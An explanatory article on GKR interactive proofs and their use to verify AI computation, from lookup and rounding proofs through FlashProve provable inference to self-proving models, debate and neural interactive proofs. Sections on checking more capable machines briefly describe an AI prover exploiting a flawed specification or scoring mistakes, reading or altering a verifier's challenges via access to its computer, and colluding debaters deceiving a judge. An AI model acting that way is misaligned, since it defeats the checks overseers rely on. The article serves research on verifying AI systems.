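Blockchains use SNARKs to let many computers check a batch of transactions without repeating the work. In October 2025, Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, published a tutorial on GKR, which blockchain developers use for proofs about hashes and lookups. A proof about a blockchain may cover an enormous number of hashes. They all run the same small circuit on different data, so the wiring is regular. With GKR, the prover does not have to commit to the many intermediate values in each hash.

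A lookup proof shows that every number in a long list appears in a fixed table, such as the integers from 0 to 255. One method turns this into an equation between two sums of fractions. A circuit can add the fractions in pairs, then add the results in pairs, and so on, keeping numerators and denominators separate. Since a/b + c/d = (ad + bc)/(bd), each step needs only additions and multiplications. With GKR, the prover again doesn't have to commit to the intermediate sums.

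### Neural networks and rounding

Neural networks run in floating-point arithmetic, which keeps a limited number of digits and rounds after every operation, so the result can depend on the order of the operations. With three significant digits, 1,000 + 4 rounds to 1,000, and adding another 4 changes nothing. Adding the two 4s first gives 8, and 1,000 + 8 rounds to 1,010. Different chips add numbers in different orders, so two honest runs of the same model can differ slightly. A finite field has no useful notion of closeness, so a result that is off by one in the last digit fails the check just like any other wrong result.

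Most proof systems therefore replace floating-point numbers with scaled integers. With a scale of 16, 1.3 becomes 21 and 1.7 becomes 27. Their product, 567, is scaled by 16 twice, so the circuit has to divide it by 16 and round. Additions and multiplications cannot do this directly. Instead, the prover supplies the quotient 35 and the remainder 7, and the verifier checks that 567 = 16·35 + 7. The result, 35/16, is about 2.19, while the true product is 2.21. The verifier must also check that the remainder is small, because otherwise the prover could choose any quotient and adjust the remainder to match. That check is a comparison, and Cormode and colleagues knew of no compact arithmetic circuit for comparing two field elements. Lookup proofs are one way to make the comparison.

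Rounding reduces GKR's advantage over systems that use more commitments. The prover supplies the quotients and remainders, so they count as inputs, which it must either commit to or disclose. Liang and colleagues disclose them. Their small test model, HND-32M, has eight blocks, and a text of only eight tokens (words or parts of words) requires disclosing about 260,000 integers, or two megabytes, per block. The rounding did little harm, since after all eight blocks the integer version had a relative error of at most 0.00014 compared with the original model.

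In Liang and colleagues' tests, published in July 2026, proving one block took about 41 seconds and produced a proof of about 19 kilobytes. Checking the proof took 0.207 seconds, 2.29 times as long as the 0.091 seconds needed to recompute the block. But the verifier needs only commitments to the weights, not the weights themselves. For HND-124M, a larger model with 12 blocks, proving eight tokens took about 18 minutes and checking took 2.8 seconds.

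These proofs cover only the part of the model that consists of additions and multiplications. The steps that turn text into numbers, compute the scaling factors inside the network and choose the next token lie outside them. In addition, the verifier hands the scan of the disclosed integers to a separate worker, and has to assume that this worker and the prover do not collude. Gailly, Hishon-Rezaizadeh and colleagues (2026), in *DeepProve*, aim at the whole task, with a system for verifying language-model inference from end to end. (Inference is the running of a trained model, as opposed to its training.)

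### FlashProve

Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models*, published on November 2, 2026, presents FlashProve, a prototype for a much larger model. Anthropic's Frontier Red Team built it with researchers at EPFL, MIT and the company StarkWare. A user of a hosted model cannot tell whether a reply came from the advertised model, from a cheaper one substituted by a routing service, or from an attacker who tampered with the output. With FlashProve, the provider commits to a model once and then proves for each reply that this model produced it. Anthropic describes the proof as a zkSNARK, a family that includes both GKR-based systems and systems built on other methods.

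The test model was Llama 4 Maverick, which has 400 billion parameters. It is a mixture-of-experts model, meaning that each token passes through only some of the weights, in this case about 17 billion. The prover loads the weights in segments the size of a layer, so it runs on a single GPU with 80 gigabytes of memory, plus about 290 gigabytes of ordinary memory. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, gives these measurements for one Nvidia H100 GPU with 24 processor cores:

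| Measurement | Result |
|---|---|
| Committing to the weights | about 39 minutes, once for roughly 16 million requests |
| Size of the commitment | 6.5 MB |
| Proving speed | about 110 tokens per second |
| Proof for a request of 1,024 tokens | 18.78 MB |
| Checking that proof | about 17 seconds on 24 threads, 21 seconds on one |
| Cost per GPU compared with plain inference | about 72 times, and 94 times at the heaviest load |

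The baseline was the same model in 8-bit floating point on eight H100s, running under vLLM, a widely used program for serving language models. At 110 tokens per second, the prover takes about nine seconds for 1,024 tokens, so checking the proof takes longer than producing it. But the client needs no GPU, and it downloads a 6.5-megabyte commitment instead of 400 billion weights, which would take up about 400 gigabytes at one byte each.

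The FlashProve team used Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs, to prove that the protocol is complete and sound and hides private data. They also wrote a slow reference verifier in Lean and proved that it accepts only statements that the soundness theorem covers. A faster C++ verifier, intended for everyday use, agreed with the Lean version on every test proof. But the team warns that the paper, the Lean protocol and the running code may not describe exactly the same system, and somebody has to compare the Lean statements by hand. The prover's code has no formal verification. A mistake there cannot make a sound verifier accept a false claim, but it could leak private data.

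### Interactive proofs for wizards

*Delegating Computation with Approximate Arithmetic: Interactive Proofs for Wizards* (Das, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) extends GKR so that both parties can round, as in floating-point arithmetic. The circuit works with complex numbers, and the prover claims that its output y is close to the exact output. If the error is at most Δ₀, the verifier always accepts the honest prover. If the error is more than a larger value Δ, the verifier rejects with high probability, whatever the prover does. There is no guarantee for errors between Δ₀ and Δ.

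Adding a small tolerance to every check of the original protocol would not be enough. GKR's soundness depends on how rarely a nonzero polynomial is exactly zero at a random point, but over the complex numbers a polynomial can be small at many points without being zero. A cheating prover could shrink its error a little in every round until it fits within the tolerance.

To limit this, Das and colleagues have the verifier draw its challenges from N evenly spaced points on the unit circle, the complex numbers of absolute value 1. If a polynomial of degree at most D has maximum absolute value M on the circle, its absolute value at a random challenge is at most αM with probability at most D(α^(1/D) + 1/N). The error therefore rarely shrinks by more than a known factor in each round. Starting from the tolerance of the final input check, Das and colleagues work backward to find how large an error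 at the output must be for the verifier to catch it.

They also had to replace the line that GKR uses to merge two claims about a layer, because most points on such a line lie off the circle. Instead, the prover states the values a and b at two points, and the verifier picks a random λ on the circle and carries forward a claim about a + λb. The prover has to state both values before it learns λ, so errors in them can cancel only by luck.

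All this requires very precise numbers. Das and colleagues prove that a number of bits proportional to the circuit's depth, up to logarithmic factors, is enough. Their protocol would take about 6,000 sum-check rounds for the circuit with 100 layers of 2^20 gates. For a soundness error of 1/2, their formula allows for a loss of about 33 bits per round, or roughly 200,000 bits in total, so a single number in the prover's messages would take about 25 kilobytes. Fewer bits may be enough in practice, since the formula gives only an upper bound.

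The honest prover also needs high precision, because its output must be within the tiny threshold Δ₀ of the exact result. The output of a neural network in ordinary 8- or 16-bit arithmetic is far less accurate than that, so a provider would have to repeat the computation with many more digits before it could prove anything. Once the provider has sufficiently accurate gate values, it can compute its messages with O(S log S) operations, using only logarithmically more bits than the messages contain.

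## What such proofs can establish about AI systems

With a system like FlashProve, a provider can prove that the advertised model produced a reply, but not that the reply is true or safe. If a user asks a hosted language model for the capital of Australia and it answers Sydney, the provider can still give a valid proof, even though the capital is Canberra. The provider could also give a valid proof for a reply containing instructions for making a poison.

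People can easily confuse three claims about an AI system: that a program ran correctly, that an answer is correct, and that the system behaves as people want. GKR proves that a given circuit has a given output on a given input, which is enough to show that a program ran correctly. It can show that an answer is correct only if a program defines what counts as correct. For a sorting task, that program checks that the output is in order and has the same entries as the input. For a question about a capital city, a program could compare the answer with an agreed list, and a proof would show that the answer matches the list.

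Good behavior is harder to turn into a program. A developer could train a second neural network to score replies for harm and then prove that a reply received a low score. But the proof would not show whether the network scores harm correctly.

Behavior also includes replies that the system has not given yet. In principle, a circuit could run the model on every possible input in parallel and combine the results. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10^50 prompts of ten tokens. Combining that many results in pairs adds only about 170 layers, so the verifier's work would stay manageable, but the honest prover would have to run the model 10^50 times.

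In a lecture at the University of Oxford in March 2025, Goldwasser said that she wanted to work on alignment, the effort to make AI systems do what people intend, but would have to define it herself because "there are no definitions". She explained that cryptographers define the task, the adversary and what counts as a secure solution, and then prove that their construction meets the definition.

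### Checking a more capable machine

GKR's verifier can be far weaker than its prover, which suggests using such proofs on machines more capable than the people or programs that check them. The argument for doing so has four premises:

- The task has an exact specification.
- The computation is shallow enough for the verifier to save work.
- The prover cannot predict the verifier's challenges.
- Soundness does not depend on the prover's ability.

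If all four hold, the verifier can rely on an accepted result without knowing anything about the prover's abilities or intentions.

An exact specification can still be the wrong one. If a specification for work schedules forbids overlapping jobs but doesn't require every job to appear, an empty schedule satisfies it. The same problem arises in mathematics, where Lean can mechanically check a proof but not whether the theorem expresses what people meant. According to *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026), a post on the cryptographer Matthew Green's blog, formal proofs about attacks on ciphers are "highly sensitive" to how the theorem is stated, and checking the statement often takes human experts. A more capable prover makes such gaps more dangerous because it is better at finding outputs that satisfy the specification but not its purpose.

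Depth is less of an obstacle for language models than their token-by-token generation might suggest. Each token depends on the ones before it, but the verifier already has the whole reply, so a circuit can check in parallel whether the model would have chosen each token given the preceding ones. The circuit's depth depends mainly on the number of blocks in the network, and hardly at all on the length of the reply. If the model picks tokens at random, the random numbers have to be part of the input.

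The circuit for training is much deeper, because each update starts from the weights that the previous one produced. If a training run has a million updates and the circuit for each has 10,000 layers, then at 40 rounds per layer and 50 milliseconds per round, the exchange would take more than 600 years. The verifier's work could still be tiny compared with the training, since every layer contains an enormous number of operations. But a practical proof of training would have to remove the interaction, and would then lose the unconditional guarantee.

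GKR's guarantee assumes that the prover cannot predict the verifier's challenges, and whether that holds depends on the verifier's equipment. For the 100-layer circuit over the field of 2^61 − 1 elements, the verifier needs about 4,100 challenges, or 31 kilobytes of random bits. Computers usually stretch a short random seed into a long sequence of random-looking numbers. A prover with unlimited computing power could work out the seed from the early challenges and predict the rest. To keep the guarantee in full, the verifier needs a physical source of randomness for all its challenges. It also has to run on a computer the prover cannot access, because the theorem assumes that the prover can only exchange messages with the verifier. An AI system with access to that computer could read the challenges in advance or change the verdict.

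Interactive proofs differ from arguments in the last premise. GKR's soundness rests on facts about polynomials, which hold however intelligent the prover is. Arguments also assume that certain problems are too hard for the prover. The evidence for such an assumption is mostly that cryptographers have tried for years to solve the problem and failed, and that evidence is weaker if the prover is better at mathematics than those cryptographers.

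AI systems have already found weaknesses in cryptography. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports that researchers used Claude Mythos Preview to significantly weaken HAWK, a signature scheme designed to resist quantum computers. They also found a new attack on a version of the AES cipher with fewer rounds than the standard. Neither result affected systems in use.

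On December 5, 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI jointly announced that each had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Their researchers found them separately while testing unreleased models. The companies said the weaknesses lie in the underlying mathematics and are not an immediate threat to the public. They named no algorithms, so the announcement does not show that any proof system is broken.

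The Rupture Brief (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always Existed*, points out that the companies' statement leaves open whether elliptic-curve cryptography is affected. KZG commitments depend on elliptic curves. But the companies said the findings do not affect the post-quantum standards of NIST, the US standards agency. One of those standards is a signature scheme built entirely from ordinary hash functions, which suggests that commitments built from the same hash functions are also unaffected.

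To avoid these assumptions, the verifier has to do without a commitment, so it needs the model's weights and has to go through all of them once to evaluate their extension. Llama 4 Maverick has 400 billion weights, and running it on 1,024 tokens takes about 17 trillion multiplications. The verifier would therefore do at best about 40 times less work than running the model, and handling the data for rounding would reduce that saving. It could save more by checking many replies in one batch, with a single pass through the weights. A provider that keeps its weights secret cannot offer this check, so its users have to rely on commitments, and therefore on cryptographic assumptions.

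### Rothblum's work on correct answers

Since 2008, Rothblum has also worked on proofs about what a model has learned and whether its answers are correct. In *Interactive Proofs for Verifying Machine Learning* (2021), he, Goldwasser, Jonathan Shafer and Amir Yehudayoff consider a buyer who wants to know whether a trained model is nearly as accurate as the best model of its type. The buyer can estimate the model's error from a modest number of labeled examples. It is harder to establish that no other model of that type would do much better, and the untrusted seller has to help prove this.

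For a fixed accuracy, learning one class of functions, built from d thresholds, takes a number of examples proportional to d, while verification takes only about √d, up to logarithmic factors. But Goldwasser and her co-authors proved that for another class, verification needs almost as many examples as learning. With Tal Herman, Rothblum also designed protocols that use relatively few samples to check an untrusted prover's claims about properties of an unknown probability distribution, such as its entropy.

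A model's accuracy is an average and gives no guarantee for any particular answer. In *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness* (2024), Rothblum, by then at Apple, and his coauthors Amit, Goldwasser and Orr Paradise propose training a model to prove each of its answers to a fixed verification algorithm.

Their experiment used greatest common divisors. The greatest common divisor of 212 and 159 is 53, and the model proves this by giving two integers, 1 and −1, for which 1·212 + (−1)·159 = 53. The verifier checks this equation and that 53 divides both numbers. Any common divisor of 212 and 159 also divides every sum of their multiples, including 53, so it cannot be larger than 53. If the model answered 1 instead, it could not find integers that satisfy the equation, because every sum of multiples of 212 and 159 is a multiple of 53. If it answered 106, the division check would fail. This very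 simple interactive proof has a single message, no random challenges and zero soundness error.

Amit and colleagues trained a small transformer with 6.3 million parameters on pairs of numbers up to 10,000. They used three methods:

- Transcript Learning trains the model to imitate recorded exchanges that the verifier accepted. For tasks with a doubly efficient proof such as GKR, a developer can produce these records by running the honest prover.
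- Reinforcement Learning from Verifier Feedback (RLVF) has the model generate its own answers and proofs, and reinforces those that the verifier accepts. The model must already succeed some of the time, so the researchers first trained it with Transcript Learning.
- Annotated Transcript Learning adds intermediate steps to the records, in this case from Euclid's algorithm for computing the divisor.

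They tested the models on 1,000 new pairs:

| Training | Correct answers | Correct answers with a valid proof |
|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 99.8% | not applicable |
| Transcript Learning | 98.8% | 60.3% |
| Transcript Learning, then RLVF | 98.9% | 78.3% |
| Annotated Transcript Learning | 98.6% | 96.0% |

RLVF took four million iterations, compared with 100,000 for each of the transcript methods. The models trained on annotations proved answers that needed more steps of Euclid's algorithm than the annotations contained, so they had learned to do more than copy those steps.

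Training determines only how often the model produces a valid proof. Soundness comes from the verifier, whose checks reject every wrong divisor, no matter which model proposes it or how that model was trained. After Transcript Learning alone, the model gave many correct answers that it could not prove. A user would have to discard these answers or ask again, but the missing proofs would never lead the user to accept a wrong answer. In general, if the verifier has soundness error s and accepts a fraction β of a model's answers, at least a fraction β − s of all the model's answers are correct.

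A sound verifier also helps during training. Reinforcement learning can teach a model to exploit mistakes in how a developer scores its answers. A sound verifier accepts a wrong answer, and so rewards it, with probability at most s, although the model can still exploit a mistake in the specification. Amit and colleagues regard reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards, a widely used method for training language models, as an implementation of RLVF.

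In one paper on AI, Rothblum and his co-authors call trust between a model and its user "fundamental" and propose using verification algorithms to establish it. They note as a limitation that their methods require a separate model for each task.

### Language models as provers

Larger language models can also try to follow a proof protocol without special training. In *Interactive Proofs as a Unified Framework*, Shu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested ten models this way. Their benchmark, MERLIN-BENCH, appeared in November 2026 and has 100 cases. In 36, the agent sends one certificate, such as a list of true-or-false values that satisfies a set of logical conditions. Another 40 require an exchange with a verifier that sends random challenges, and the remaining 24 use existing proof checkers such as Lean. The agent can write and run code but has only ten minutes and one attempt.

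Seven of the 40 interactive cases use GKR. The agent receives a circuit with its inputs, computes the output and proves it correct layer by layer over the field of 2^61 − 1 elements. The smallest circuit has seven layers and multiplies two lists of 64 numbers entry by entry, then adds the products. Others sort records or find which points of a network are connected. Three circuits include a layer of 262,144 or 524,288 gates, most of which have no effect on the output. The prover must still include them in its calculations because the layer's multilinear extension depends on every gate.

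GPT-5.6 Sol did best on the interactive cases, with 24 of 40, followed by Claude 5 Opus with 18. Kimi K3 solved three. Many failures had little to do with mathematics. GPT-5.6 Terra made practical errors, such as sending a malformed message or losing track of the exchange, in 45 percent of its interactive cases, and GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 17.5 percent.

Shu and colleagues also gave Terra different kinds of advice. It solved nine of the 40 cases without advice and the same number with general hints about the method. Practical advice, such as recording the verifier's messages and leaving time for the final submission, raised this to 14. An explanation of how each case was built, with a strategy for solving it, raised it to 22.

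All the claims in the benchmark are true, so the scores measure how well agents can act as honest provers, not whether they could deceive a verifier. In the GKR cases, any prover's chance of deceiving the verifier is below 2^−49. A company that wants to prove a computation with GKR doesn't need a language model, since ordinary software can compute the prover's messages. A capable model is more useful when the proof is hard to find, as it often is in mathematics.

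### Tasks without a formal specification

Many tasks have no program that defines a correct answer. *Neural Interactive Proofs* (Hammond and Adam-Day, 2024), presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2025, considers programming tasks that are described in ordinary language and depend on unstated knowledge about the world. A powerful model writes the code. A weaker but trusted model questions the powerful one and decides whether the code meets the description.

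In this approach, the verifier is a neural network that learns from labeled examples what to ask and how to decide. Hammond and Adam-Day distinguish between training it for low average error and training it for low worst-case error. A verifier with a low average error can still accept a particular piece of bad code if the prover argues for it well. Low worst-case error is closer to soundness, because the verifier would resist such arguments on every input. But the training data contain only some of the possible inputs, and training explores only some of the possible provers. The method therefore relies on the assumptions that the labels are correct and that what the verifier learned carries over to new inputs and new attempts to deceive it, rather than on a theorem like GKR's.

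The rules of the training game matter too. In an earlier design by Anil and colleagues, the prover sends one message and the verifier decides. Hammond and Adam-Day show that a best strategy for the verifier in this game is neither necessary nor sufficient for a valid proof system. Their own protocol lets the verifier ask questions over several rounds. With ideal players, this extends the problems covered from NP to everything solvable with polynomial memory, the same range as classical interactive proofs.

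Debate uses two competing provers. Jonah Brown-Cohen, Geoffrey Irving and Georgios Piliouras developed doubly-efficient debate, a version for computations that include human judgments. For example, a long analysis may repeatedly depend on whether a person would find a source reliable. In the simplest version, one prover writes out every step, including its predictions of the human judgments. The other prover points to a step it considers wrong, and the human judge checks only that step. As Hammond and Adam-Day report, the number of judgments the human must make stays constant however long the computation is, provided it takes polynomial time.

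As in GKR, the honest prover also needs only polynomial time. But the guarantee assumes that someone can break the task into steps of this kind, that the provers can predict human judgments, and that the judge is right about the disputed step. It also requires a prover that exposes errors, so it fails if the two provers cooperate to deceive the judge. When human answers vary at random, Brown-Cohen and his co-authors also assume that small changes in their probabilities have little effect on the final result.

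Experiments with language models have so far given debate only modest support. According to Hammond and Adam-Day, Kenton and colleagues found in 2024 that judges did better with two debating models than with a single model arguing its case, but that debate had a relatively limited advantage over the judge working alone. Kenton and colleagues suggested that one reason was that they had not trained their models to debate. Arnesen and colleagues did train the debaters and found that this made judges more accurate.

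Human judges also differ from GKR's verifier in how repetition affects their errors. Repeating GKR reduces its error quickly because the runs are independent, but a person who finds a false argument convincing once will probably find it convincing again on later readings. Earlier work by Zhang and Sedoc assumed an idealized verifier and independent rounds, while *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) treats a person who reviews a model's answer as a verifier that can make mistakes.
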